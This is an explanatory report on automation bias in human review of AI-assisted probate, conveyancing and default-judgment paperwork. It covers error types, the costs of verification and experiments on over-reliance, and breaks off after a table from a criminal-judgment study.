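# Automation bias in human review of routine, high-volume legal paperwork assisted by AI

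## Routine legal paperwork and the places where AI and a human reviewer come in

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first studied it in pilots, who sometimes followed a faulty instrument or overlooked a problem because no alarm had sounded. A similar situation now arises in law offices, where artificial intelligence (AI) software drafts or reviews documents and a person approves the result before it goes to a court, a registry or a client.

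Much routine legal paperwork is undisputed, such as an executor's application to deal with an estate, the purchase of a house, or a creditor's request for judgment against a debtor who never answered. Nobody appears to have directly measured how well lawyers catch errors in AI-assisted probate or conveyancing files. The evidence on automation bias comes mostly from non-legal tasks, with a few trials on other legal work, so applying it to these files is an inference.

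### What makes the work routine

Legal work is routine when the same steps and forms work for nearly every client. The law is mostly settled, and the facts change from one file to the next, such as who died and when, which house is involved, or how much the debtor owes.

Routine legal paperwork is high-volume when an office handles hundreds or thousands of such files. HM Land Registry, the government body that keeps the register of land ownership in England and Wales, publishes figures on the applications that firms lodge. Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, cites its figures for two firms in October 2026. ONP Solicitors, a large conveyancing firm, made 10,396 applications concerning registered land, while Alecto, a new firm that builds its service around AI, made 23. ONP's total averages roughly 470 a day across the whole firm over the month's 22 working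 days, but it doesn't show how many any one person signs off. Mortgage Solutions' *Register changes hit 4.6 million as digital applications reach 98%* (2026) reports that the registry counted 4.6 million changes to the register and that nearly all applications were digital.

An uncontested matter is legal business in which no opposing party examines the papers, either because nobody objects or because the other side does not respond. In a contested lawsuit, the opponent's lawyer has a strong incentive to find errors such as a wrong date or an unsupported sum. When there is no opponent, that job falls to the reviewer, the person who checks AI-assisted work before someone signs, files or grants it. The reviewer may be a solicitor, a licensed conveyancer (a property lawyer with a separate qualification), a paralegal or a court employee. A court clerk, registry, lender, opponent or beneficiary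 may still examine the file after the reviewer signs off. Any such later examination is a downstream check, and how much it can catch depends on the kind of file.

### Three files

**An application for a grant of probate.** When someone dies leaving a will, the executors usually need a grant of probate, the court document that proves their authority to collect the assets, pay the debts and distribute the rest. In England and Wales they apply to the Probate Service, part of HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS). Executors can fill in the application themselves. If they use a law firm, a paralegal or solicitor typically gathers the original will and fills in the form with the details of the death, the value of the estate and the inheritance tax position. The executors, or the practitioner on their behalf, sign a statement that the contents are true.

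Court staff then compare the application with the will. They check that the dead person and two witnesses signed the will, that the names match, that the form accounts for every executor, and that the tax authority has dealt with the estate where it needs to. They have a fair chance of noticing a misspelt name, which is an example of wrong content, meaning an error visible in the document. If the firm forgot a savings account, the error is missing content, meaning something left out. Staff work from the papers, which look complete and give no sign of the omission. Anyone who objects to the grant can delay it by entering a notice called a caveat, but usually nobody does.

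Residential conveyancing is the legal work of transferring a home from seller to buyer. The seller's conveyancer sends a draft contract with a copy of the title, which is the registered record of who owns the property and which rights and burdens go with it. The buyer's conveyancer reads the title, and the lease if there is one, and orders searches, which are enquiries to the local authority about planning and roads, to the water company about drains, and to data providers about matters such as flooding. The two conveyancers exchange questions and answers. The buyer's conveyancer then writes a report explaining to the buyer what the title and searches contain, and separately certifies to the mortgage lender that the title is acceptable.

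If the buyer goes ahead, the seller signs a transfer deed before a witness, the buyer pays, and the buyer's conveyancer applies to HM Land Registry to register the new owner. Each recipient sees a different part of the paperwork. The seller's lawyer reads the enquiries and the transfer but never the report to the buyer. The buyer reads the report but usually cannot tell what it omits. The registry examines the application and the deed, and has no reason to ask what advice the buyer received. A restriction is an entry that blocks registration until someone meets a condition, such as obtaining a certificate from the building's management company. If the report omits a restriction, the registry will raise it, but only after the buyer has paid. If the report omits a covenant against running a business from the house, registration can go through without anyone noticing.

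A court gives a default judgment to a claimant when the defendant does not respond. In England and Wales, a defendant to an ordinary money claim has 14 days from service (formal delivery) of the particulars of the claim to file a defence, or 28 days from service if they file an acknowledgment first. After that, the claimant or their lawyer completes and signs a short request stating the sum, interest and costs. If the sum is fixed, court staff can enter judgment without a hearing. They check that the file shows the claim was served, that the deadline has passed and that no defence has been filed. They do not investigate whether the debt exists. In US federal courts, similarly, a clerk enters judgment for a definite sum based on the claimant's sworn statement, while other cases go to a judge. State courts have their own rules.

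The conveyance is not strictly "uncontested", since lawyers on both sides argue over terms. It belongs here because nobody with an opposing interest reads the report, the document on which the buyer relies most. In the default judgment, the defendant has such an interest but has not appeared.

### How offices divide the work between software and people

In one arrangement, AI drafts and a person approves. Koala Legal, a conveyancing firm in Sheffield, works partly this way. Its software drafts both replies to the other side's enquiries and reports on title. According to Rose (2026), in *AI-driven conveyancing start-up set to expand nationally*, nothing goes to the other side until a conveyancer has looked at it. The reviewer receives finished text and could meet that requirement either by comparing it with the underlying documents or by reading it only for sense.

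The order of work is different when AI checks a document and a person decides. Someone else, perhaps a client filling in a form, has produced the document, and the software compares it with other records and marks apparent errors. *Farringdon launches an AI conveyancing agency to beat homemoving stress* (Murray-West, 2026) describes such tools at Farringdon, a London conveyancing firm, where AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) flag inconsistent or missing answers in sellers' forms. The reviewer receives a list of flags, and an empty list may mean either that the form is sound or that the software missed a fault.

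In another arrangement, AI does the work and people inspect only a sample of the files or the exceptions, meaning files that the software or a rule has flagged. Most files then leave the office without anyone having read them through. Sampling predates AI, and Ed Boulle, who leads Farringdon, says in Today's Conveyancer's *Legal-technology founder launches AI powered conveyancing firm* that conveyancing firms of any real size already sample files to gauge their risk. His firm is experimenting with a compliance agent that would monitor every transaction instead. The agent would cover more files, but people would still see mainly what it flagged.

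A single firm can use all of these on the same purchase. At Koala, the conveyancer approves drafts to the other side, but the software files an incoming memorandum of sale and starts ordering searches without waiting for anyone to open the email. It also answers clients' requests for updates on WhatsApp. A document summary can involve two of these arrangements at once. A lawyer who reads a two-page summary of an eighty-page lease and passes it on to the client is approving a draft, but she is also relying on the software to have picked out the clauses that mattered.

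### What is in use in late 2026

Conveyancing has the most visible deployments. In *Conveyancing and AI*, an article for the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales, Morjaria says AI can be used for title checks, search reports, checking mortgage offers, and drafting standard forms, contracts and letters. She adds that firms can set up their own checklists, with prompts to match their practice. Her list does not show how many firms have adopted each use. Bruce Griffin, the founder of Eden Conveyancing, writes in Legal Futures' *AI-native conveyancing* (2026) that his firm, an existing business that is redesigning its procedures, uses AI on memoranda of sale and mortgage offers. Griffin has a commercial interest in the technology, but he warns that it can misread information and perform poorly on certain types of document.

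Orbital, a company that Boulle co-founded, sells software that summarises titles, leases, deeds, searches and lenders' requirements. He told Today's Conveyancer that it powers more than 200,000 property transactions a year worldwide, including almost 10% of residential transactions in England and Wales. *New residential conveyancing firm enters property market* (Jones, 2026) instead gives a share of one in ten for the whole United Kingdom and attributes the 200,000 to UK law firms. Both versions come from the company, and neither has a published counting method. The second also refers to transactions completed by conveyancers who use the software, who may have used it only lightly on many of them. Even so, if the figure is roughly right, AI summaries are already used in ordinary house purchases well beyond the handful of firms that advertise themselves as AI businesses.

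Farringdon, which Boulle announced in April 2026, is one of those firms. It was due to start taking client instructions in May, with six conveyancing lawyers. Some of them build and evaluate the AI workflows, others run the cases, and a head of legal practice oversees the work and handles problems that staff escalate. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC), one of the profession's regulators, supervises the firm. Jones reports that a named solicitor oversees every transaction and that the firm first sought referrals of sellers. The buyer's report on title, where an omission can do the most harm, would therefore not have been its main product at first. Farringdon plans to pass its tools on to the other firms that use Orbital, so its choices about where a person must check the work could spread.

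Keith, a London start-up, planned to go further. Artificial Lawyer's *AI-First 'Keith' Bags £2m For Property Work* (2026) reports that its founders announced £2m of funding in March 2026. Legal Futures' *Meet Keith* gives the fullest account of the design. It describes a network of 38 specialised agents with instructions to flag problems to a member of staff. People would be in charge of critical points such as the transfer of funds, at least initially. The company expected to automate about 80% of the process. It did not explain what the percentage measures, and 80% of the steps could be a much smaller share of the decisions that can go wrong. Andy Shovel, a co-founder, expected each fee-earner to oversee more cases than a counterpart at a traditional firm. He also thought the regulator would probably want human oversight at more points than the work needed in practice.

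It remains unconfirmed whether Keith is trading. According to Legal Futures, it was still seeking authorisation from the CLC in the spring and hoped to open at the end of the summer. Griffin's December 2026 article mentions the launch of Keith and Farringdon together, which suggests that Keith has opened. But he runs a rival firm, and he cites no licence, opening date or completed sale. The 80% figure is therefore best read as a forecast made before launch.

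Alecto claims £6m in annualised revenue within eight months of trading and more than £1bn of property transactions, but Rose points out that it made only those 23 applications in October. The count is a rough measure, because the buyer's side normally applies for registration and a firm that acts for many sellers would show few applications. Still, the gap makes it unwise to infer the number of AI-handled purchases from a press release. The same caution applies to LEXcelerate, which was still seeking authorisation when it promised to cut the lawyer's part in a remortgage to 15 minutes, as Legal Futures reported in *Just 15 minutes of lawyer work*.

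There is less evidence on probate. Bentley, writing in August 2026 for lawyers who handle wills and estates, cites a poll at the Law Society's annual conference for this field in which 45% of attendees used AI regularly and another 28% planned to explore it within three months. People who attend a conference may be keener on new tools than their colleagues, and the poll does not separate probate applications from research or correspondence. One of Bentley's interviewees, Natasha Holme of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uses AI to compare a draft will with the client's instructions and to look for arithmetical errors in estate accounts. Those tasks are closely related to probate paperwork, but Holme works on disputes, and her examples do not establish that firms let AI complete the application for a grant.

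The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-driven firm that acts for claimants in debt claims, according to *Authorising the Algorithm* (San Miguel, 2025).

Among the bodies that receive this paperwork, HM Land Registry has published the most about its plans. Its *Testing our approach to faster, sustainable services* (2023) reports that in December 2023 caseworkers checked every application for errors or omissions before starting work on it, and often had to send out requisitions, which are requests for further information. The agency has since been moving part of that check to the point when the conveyancer submits the form. In Government Transformation's *HM Land Registry to save 300,000 hrs of citizens' time*, Mark Gray, the agency's chief transformation and technology officer, speaks of preventing errors upfront and automating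 routine tasks. The 2026/27 business plan, covered in Legal Futures' *Land Registry eyes "step-change in automation" with digital remortgage*, extends automation to residential mortgage applications so that caseworkers can concentrate on complex ones. This is close to the arrangement in which people see only the exceptions. In *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025), the agency says it is introducing automation carefully because of the integrity of the register.

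Automation of this sort need not involve AI. A fixed rule can reject a form with an empty box, and its failures are easier to predict than an AI's. HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes the agency's clearest use of AI, a separate tool that helps move local authorities' records of land charges into a central register. Local land charges are burdens such as planning conditions, and a buyer's search draws on these records. If the people who check the transfer missed an error, it would reach the conveyancer in an official search result, and she would have little reason to suspect it.

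These developments at the registry do not show whether the courts use AI. It is still to be established whether HMCTS staff use it when they check probate applications or requests for default judgment. The same is true of US clerks' offices, where practice varies by court. The later discussion of legal trials covers a study of default judgments in Los Angeles.

### Automation bias, complacency and the reviewer's two ways of failing

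Automation bias concerns what a person does with a particular output, while automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. A conveyancer who has read two hundred accurate title summaries may be less likely to open the register for the next one, or may read less of it. This is complacency even if the summary is accurate and no harm follows. Automation bias can occur without such a history, as when a trainee accepts the first summary she sees because it is fluent and cites the right entries. The two often occur together, since someone who has stopped looking at the source has only the AI's version to rely on.

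Morjaria similarly warns that, without clear boundaries, some people could become complacent or rely on AI outputs instead of their own expertise. She is giving a practitioner's judgement about a risk and does not measure how often this happens in conveyancing firms.

A reviewer can fail by following a wrong suggestion, which psychologists call an error of commission. For example, the software drafts a request for default judgment with interest calculated from the wrong date, and the paralegal approves the total, even though she could have worked out the correct figure from the claim form on the same screen.

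A reviewer can also fail to act because the system flagged nothing, which psychologists call an error of omission. For example, the software compares a probate application with the will but doesn't flag that the application omits the second executor. The solicitor takes the lack of a flag to mean that the form is complete. In Bentley's article, Holme sympathetically explains why this reassurance appeals to lawyers: "It's knowing you haven't missed something." The reassurance is justified only to the extent that the software can find what is missing, which the lawyer relying on it may never have tested.

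These two failures of the reviewer are distinct from the two kinds of error in the document, wrong content and missing content. A reviewer can miss a wrong sum because a checking tool did not flag it. If a draft report to a buyer leaves out a covenant, the conveyancer who approves it both follows a bad draft and overlooks a gap. An experiment that counts only how often people accept a false statement therefore covers at most part of the problem.

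Reviewers also miss some errors for reasons other than the AI's influence. A tired conveyancer who reads the whole register herself may still overlook a covenant. Over-reliance, in the strict sense, means accepting a wrong AI output when the same person, or a comparable one, would have got the answer right unaided. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing reviewers who had the AI's output with reviewers who worked without it, on files whose errors are already known. An office that runs every file through the software can't make this comparison from its own records.

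## The errors AI leaves in routine documents, and what it takes to find them

How hard an error is to catch depends a good deal on where the evidence of it lies. If an AI-drafted report gives the wrong ground rent, the conveyancer can find the error by opening the lease. If the report contains a sound clause that doesn't suit the buyer, the conveyancer can catch the problem only if she knows what the buyer wanted. It therefore makes sense to sort errors by what a reviewer must check to find them.

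### Five kinds of error

All the examples in the table are imaginary. They assume the law of England and Wales.

| Error | Probate example | Conveyancing example | Where the reviewer would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scan or figure | A bank balance of £18,400 appears as £13,400 | A ground rent of £250 a year appears as £25 | The bank's letter; the lease |
| Detail from the wrong file | The executor's address belongs to an executor in another estate with the same surname | The title number belongs to the plot next door | The executor's identity documents; the title register |
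| Genuine but unsuitable clause | Standard wording keeps open a co-executor's right to apply later, though she has formally given up the role | The transfer makes the survivor of two buyers the owner of the whole house, though they wanted separate shares | Her signed form; the buyers' instructions |
| False statement of law | A letter warns that executors lose the right to apply six months after the death, but no such deadline exists | A report says that a buyer must own a flat for two years before she can extend the lease, a rule that ended in January 2025 | Current legislation or official guidance |
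| Missing content | The inheritance tax figures leave out a gift made three years before the death | The report leaves out a duty to help pay for a private road | Bank statements, if the firm has them; the title register |

Misreadings often begin with a poor scan. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a search of property deeds in Santa Clara County, California, for racial covenants, clauses that barred people of particular races from a property. Where text-recognition software had misspelled the racial terms in a bad scan, a keyword search would miss the covenant, so wrong content in the scanned text would lead to missing content in the search results.

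AI can also introduce a wrong detail after a correct first draft. *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (Ehrlich, 2026) calls this factual drift. When a language model revises a document, it generates the text again instead of copying the unchanged parts, so a date, a sum or a party's role may change between drafts without being marked. Ehrlich, an appellate lawyer in California, writes from experience with court briefs and doesn't measure how often drift happens. He also found that material from earlier in a project could affect later answers even after he told the model to ignore it. If an office handled several estates in one session, a detail from the wrong file could plausibly get into a document this way, though he doesn't discuss such a case.

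An unsuitable clause is harder to spot because nothing in it is false. In the Law Society Gazette in June 2026, Joanna Goodman quotes David Howorth of Avvoka, which sells document automation software. Howorth contrasts a made-up citation, which a reader can look up, with a real and plausible clause that is wrong for the matter. He believes problems of the second kind are starting to build up.

Ehrlich explains why careful reading alone doesn't catch such errors. Lawyers traditionally proofread by noticing what looks wrong, but an AI draft tends to look right even where it is wrong. A ground rent of £25, for example, looks as natural on the page as one of £250. An experienced reader may do worse than a novice, because she automatically supplies what ought to be there. She has to check the draft against the source to find the errors.

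### Wrong content and missing content

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) finds that the AI rules and guidance governing New York's courts and lawyers treat careful human review as sufficient protection. But he argues that reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty, "even in principle". He divides the errors in AI drafts into errors of commission (wrong content) and errors of omission (missing content). A reviewer can check wrong content against a record, such as a law report. However, nothing in the draft points to what is missing, so in his view a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do.

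The argument is convincing for a reviewer who has only the draft. If a report describes eight entries on a title and the register contains nine, she cannot find the ninth by reading the report more carefully. Links to sources do not solve this because, as Lawyers Weekly's *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden* points out, they show what supports a statement but not what the system never searched, could not read or failed to find.

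A routine file usually contains sources as well as the draft, and some of those sources are lists. HM Land Registry numbers the entries in each part of a title register, so the reviewer can tick off the numbers against the report and find any missing entry in perhaps a couple of minutes, without writing the report again. A will names its executors, so the reviewer can also check that the probate application accounts for each of them.

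Williams himself gives a reason why this should work. He contrasts AI drafting with technology-assisted review, in which software picks out the relevant documents from a closed collection in a lawsuit. Because the collection is closed, people can measure what the software missed. A title register is closed in much the same way, but nobody has a list of every authority that might have gone into a legal brief. Williams is most concerned about filings like briefs.

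A checklist sets out what a document of a given type normally contains. For a report on a flat, it might ask about ground rent, service charges and the right to make alterations. It would prompt the reviewer to notice that the report left out the ground rent, but not that it left out an odd covenant nobody had thought to list. The reviewer can catch that omission by comparing the report with its source, as long as the source sets out the covenant as a separate item. If the covenant is in the middle of a long clause on page 60 of a lease, the reviewer probably has to read the lease, which is most of the work of summarising it.

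Even redoing the whole task would miss some omissions. A solicitor who redoes a probate application from the same papers will again leave out a savings account that none of them mentions. To find it, she would have to ask the family or search for accounts. Williams's rule is therefore too generous for facts that never reached the file, though it is too strict for items that a source lists one by one. It best fits long prose documents such as leases. The section on checking methods considers whether reviewers who use lists find more omissions.

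His account of wrong content also needs qualifying. A reviewer can check the ground rent against a record, but may be able to identify an unsuitable clause only from the client's instructions, which may have been given in a phone call that nobody wrote down.

### What checking costs

The basic arithmetic is simple:

**time saved = time by hand − (AI time + checking time)**

Suppose a report on title takes 40 minutes by hand and the AI drafts one in 2 minutes. If the conveyancer then spends 10 minutes comparing the draft with the register, the work takes 12 minutes and she saves 28. If she repeats the whole job to see whether the draft left anything out, the work takes 42 minutes, 2 more than without the AI. An office that brought in AI to save time therefore always has a reason not to repeat the whole job.

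The formula leaves out the time it takes to correct errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how closely to check the result, adds a term for this. It multiplies the probability that the AI is wrong by the probability that the check detects the error and by the time needed to do the task by hand. The first probability is the prevalence, or the share of items under review that contain an error. The second is one minus the miss rate, where the miss rate is the share of erroneous items that a reviewer passes as correct. If prevalence is 10%, the miss rate is 50% and a report takes 40 minutes by hand, correction adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 minutes per report, and the saving falls from 28 minutes to 26.

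Five reports in every hundred would still go out with an error. To weigh such errors against the time saved, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task that get through, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. Suppose conveyancers working by hand let through two faulty reports in a hundred. The AI route saves 26 minutes a report but would let through three more faulty reports per hundred, so the break-even cost is 26 ÷ 0.03, or about 870 minutes. The AI route therefore saves time overall only if an average missed error takes less than about fourteen and a half hours to put right. Correcting a misspelt name would take far less, but dealing with a covenant that the buyer discovers after moving in could take far more, and the buyer, not the firm, would bear much of the cost.

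Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend checking a document. He assumes that the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. With κ at 5 minutes, a ten-minute check would find about 86% of errors. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate will spend less time checking as the tool improves. The share of documents that go out with an error therefore stays the same until the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time.

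κ depends on which documents the reviewer has in front of her. For the ninth entry on the title, it is effectively infinite if she reads only the draft, but may be a minute or two if she also has the register. On this model, giving her the right document to compare the draft against would increase accuracy more than moderately improving the AI.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting AI made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. He acknowledges that this isn't direct evidence about people.

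Checking also limits how much time a faster tool can save. OpenAI said that AI models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of AI on professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the GDPval paper put the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures. He calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes. Newer models may fail less often, but that limit remains unless people can review faster. Justin Curl, writing for Lawfare, argues that the speed of human decision-makers limits how much AI can speed up legal work without reducing oversight.

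### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, defines the net value of AI in legal practice as the efficiency gain (savings in time, salaries and other resources) minus the cost of verifying the output by hand. He argues that AI models have no built-in connection to factual accuracy and that users can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers, however, have to be honest and must not mislead the court. He infers that every gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify, so the net value will often be negligible.

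Yuvaraj thinks automated checking would not preserve the time saved, because it may have the same two flaws. His *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) presents the paradox as a hypothesis, based more on reasoning about duties and incentives than on timings. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a sympathetic commentary, also offers an illustration rather than a measurement, in which an AI completes ten hours of research with 25 citations, and checking each citation could use up most of the time saved.

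*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025) emphasizes the missing data in its critique of Yuvaraj. It adds that people make mistakes too, and that Yuvaraj relies on dated studies and on general-purpose chatbots that no careful lawyer would use for research. It also objects that he gives only one paragraph to transactional and in-house lawyers who never go to court. Much of a conveyancing firm's work is of that kind. A reader defended Yuvaraj in a comment, arguing that human researchers may be careless but they find real cases, and that the burden of verification depends as much on what AI omits as on what it includes.

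Slaw also objects that lawyers have always checked their juniors' work, so checking isn't a new task created by AI. If a paralegal takes 40 minutes over a report and a solicitor checks it for 10, the job already takes 50 minutes of staff time. With an AI draft and the same check it takes 12, a saving of 38 minutes instead of 28. But the paralegal would have read the whole register to write the report. When the AI writes it, nobody at the firm looks at the source except the solicitor, during the ten-minute check.

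Law Journal Newsletters (2026) argues that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. Routine files don't fit neatly into either category. Their sources are mostly at hand, which should make names and sums quick to check, but a single missed covenant can be serious for the buyer of a house. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is strongest for omissions from long leases, where a proper check means nearly redoing the summary, and seems weakest for names and sums. Neither Yuvaraj nor Slaw provides data on how long lawyers take to do this kind of work.

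### How often the tools are wrong

No independent source appears to have published an error rate for a commercial title or probate tool. Goodman writes that legal AI in general has no reliable accuracy statistics because the material is confidential. Williams found studies of how often particular tools fail, but none that also measured how serious the failures were or how likely a reviewer was to notice them. He mentions a judge who ran his own reliability experiments while deciding *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in New York's Surrogate's Court, which handles estates.

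For extraction from property records, the closest figures come from the Santa Clara project. The researchers fine-tuned an open Mistral model on examples of racial covenants, and it found 99.4% of the covenants in their test set with no false positives. GPT-3.5, an older model whose results are now mainly of historical interest, missed 22.9% without examples. With a few examples in its instructions, it missed only 3.9%, but its false positive rate rose to 23.9%. The 99.4% shows how well a tool can do when trained to find one well-defined clause, but a tool that summarizes titles has to pick out many kinds of entry, some of them rare.

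*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) covers work more like checking a probate form. A language model verified about 7,000 fields in 200 applications, and 76% of its results needed no human intervention. That figure is not an accuracy rate, because it includes results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit. The remaining failures included genuine errors that the model didn't detect and files that it couldn't read properly. A hurried reviewer might miss a misplaced digit in the value of an estate, although the researchers could reasonably treat such an error as harmless if an evaluator would spot it at once.

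On drafting, *Parthenon Law* (2026) analyses the failures of AI agents on legal assignments, including a system that ran GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Five causes accounted for nearly two thirds of the criteria that the agents failed: missing facts, and problems with numbers and dates, the use of legal rules, the form of the document, and coverage. The mix was similar in every practice area. These figures are shares of the failures, not error rates, and the researchers sorted the failures by cause with a script based on a judge's written reasons. Even so, missing facts and gaps in coverage both appear to be omissions, so a reviewer who checks only what is on the page would overlook an important part of what goes wrong.

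AI can also state outdated law with confidence. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 scenarios in Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% on basic questions about how contracts are formed. On ten scenarios that mostly concerned a 2018 change in the law on specific performance (a court order to carry out a contract), accuracy fell to 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI.

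The researchers also asked each system to rate its confidence out of ten. Wrong answers rated nine or higher made up 6.7% of ChatGPT's total, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's. The researchers had told each system to give a definite verdict as a "Senior Jurist", which may have raised its confidence. With ten scenarios, a single answer also changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. The study tested consumer chatbots rather than conveyancing software, but the results are a warning for any office whose standard advice depends on a rule Parliament has recently changed, such as the two-year wait before extending a lease.

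AI that checks documents also makes mistakes. Williams reports a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who planted errors in the citations of legal briefs. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably detected mismatched names and cases that did not exist, but were much less reliable when a brief misdescribed what a real case had decided. If that carries over to property work, a checking tool would be better at catching a wrong name than a summary that misstates the effect of a covenant.

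Yuvaraj cites an often-repeated finding that research tools made for law firms gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. The finding concerns an earlier generation of tools answering research questions, so it is a poor guide to how often a current tool misreads a lease.

Comparing these figures is risky because the definition of an error can greatly change the result. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI products that write up medical consultations, a task similar to summarising a file. The share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97% when the researchers changed only the standard of review. The study also mentions a vendor whose published score counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. A conveyancing firm that hears of a 2% error rate should ask whether the vendor counted omissions and who decided which ones mattered.

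A high-volume office could measure its own tool's error rate more easily than a firm that writes one-off briefs, because its files resemble each other. Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row would have to pass a full audit without a fault before the office could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.85% of the tool's drafts were defective. A firm with ONP's volume lodges that many applications in a day. But auditors might have to redo each report to find missing content, which would take about 235 hours at 40 minutes per report. Williams warns that a tool's performance can shift even within a named version, so the office would need to repeat the audit periodically.

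## Why people accept wrong suggestions: experiments on checking machine output

A conveyancer who has the lease open can check the ground rent in an AI-drafted report in a minute or two. Experiments on people who check machine output suggest several reasons why she might still approve a wrong figure. These experiments used flight simulators, criminal cases, tables of emissions, puzzles and medical cases.

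### How an answer on the screen changes the check

Suppose the report gives the ground rent as £25 a year when the lease says £250. Without the report, the conveyancer would have to find the clause, read it and write down a figure, but now she only has to decide whether to object to the report's figure.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees, usually by adjusting away from it too little. A solicitor who would have valued the contents of a house at £6,000 for probate might settle on £4,000 if the software has suggested £3,000. A lease states the ground rent, so there is no reason to compromise on that figure, but a reader who expects £25 may still misread it at a glance.

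The suggestion can also narrow a reviewer's search for evidence. If she is confirming a suggested rent, she may stop at the first clause that seems to agree with it and miss the schedule that doubles the rent after ten years. If she were finding the rent herself, she would read every clause that might affect it. Psychologists call this preference for supporting evidence confirmation bias.

A reviewer may put less effort into checking an AI's answer because the answer already exists and more reading will probably just confirm it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify. If that holds in law offices, a summary of an eighty-page lease would get less scrutiny than a figure from a one-page bank letter, even though the summary needs more.

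Objecting also takes more work than approving. A reviewer can approve with a click, but to object she has to find the right figure, correct the report and perhaps explain the change to a colleague. If she were drafting the report herself, a slight doubt would send her back to the lease, but it may not seem enough to justify changing a finished report.

Several experiments test parts of this sequence, but none follows a reviewer through all of it. The order in which people see information seems to matter, even for professionals. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

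The problem is older than AI. Survey organisations employ clerks to turn people's answers into codes, and other clerks to check the codes. Statisticians call the check dependent verification when the second clerk can see the first clerk's code. In a 2012 analysis of this work, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) draw on in *Bias in the Loop*, Lyberg and colleagues proposed that checkers try to save mental effort, use shortcuts, let their trust in the source influence them, and assume that the earlier answer followed some logic. Checking codes is repetitive clerical work on similar items, so it resembles routine file review more closely than flying an aircraft does.

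### Cockpit simulations and divided attention

The best-known early experiment on automation bias, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, used a simplified flight simulation. Eighty students had to watch gauges while doing other tasks. Some had a computer aid that announced important events and recommended actions, and the others had only the gauges. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

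When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result is a clear case of over-reliance, because a comparable group did much better at the same job without the aid. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had also found both kinds of failure among professional airline pilots in a simulator, so the students' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

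In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people direct their attention. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks to do at once. They shifted their attention from the task the machine was handling well to the tasks that still needed them. This is partly sensible, since nobody can watch everything. But each time the machine is right, checking it seems less worthwhile, and people who check less are less likely to find an error that would make them cautious again.

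Parasuraman and Manzey also described evidence that people can look at the right information without taking it in. Some participants in simulator studies opened the displays that contradicted the machine and still followed it. If this happens in conveyancing, a record that the reviewer opened the lease wouldn't prove that she had compared it with the report. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone did not prevent them.

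### Wrong advice about a defendant

Newer experiments are closer to office work. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) modelled the experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official sees the estimate and clicks a button to confirm or modify it, much as a conveyancer approves or edits a draft.

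In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group saw an assessment attributed to a fictitious AI before giving their own judgment, and the other group gave their judgment first. The assessments were right for the first two cases and wrong for the third.

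On the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Yet few people simply accepted the wrong assessment when they could confirm or modify it.

| Group | Right in their own judgment | Right when confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | Chose "medium" | Accepted the wrong assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
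| AI first (76 people) | 28 | 26 | 35 | 15 |
| Own judgment first (74 people) | 49 | 32 | 32 | 10 |

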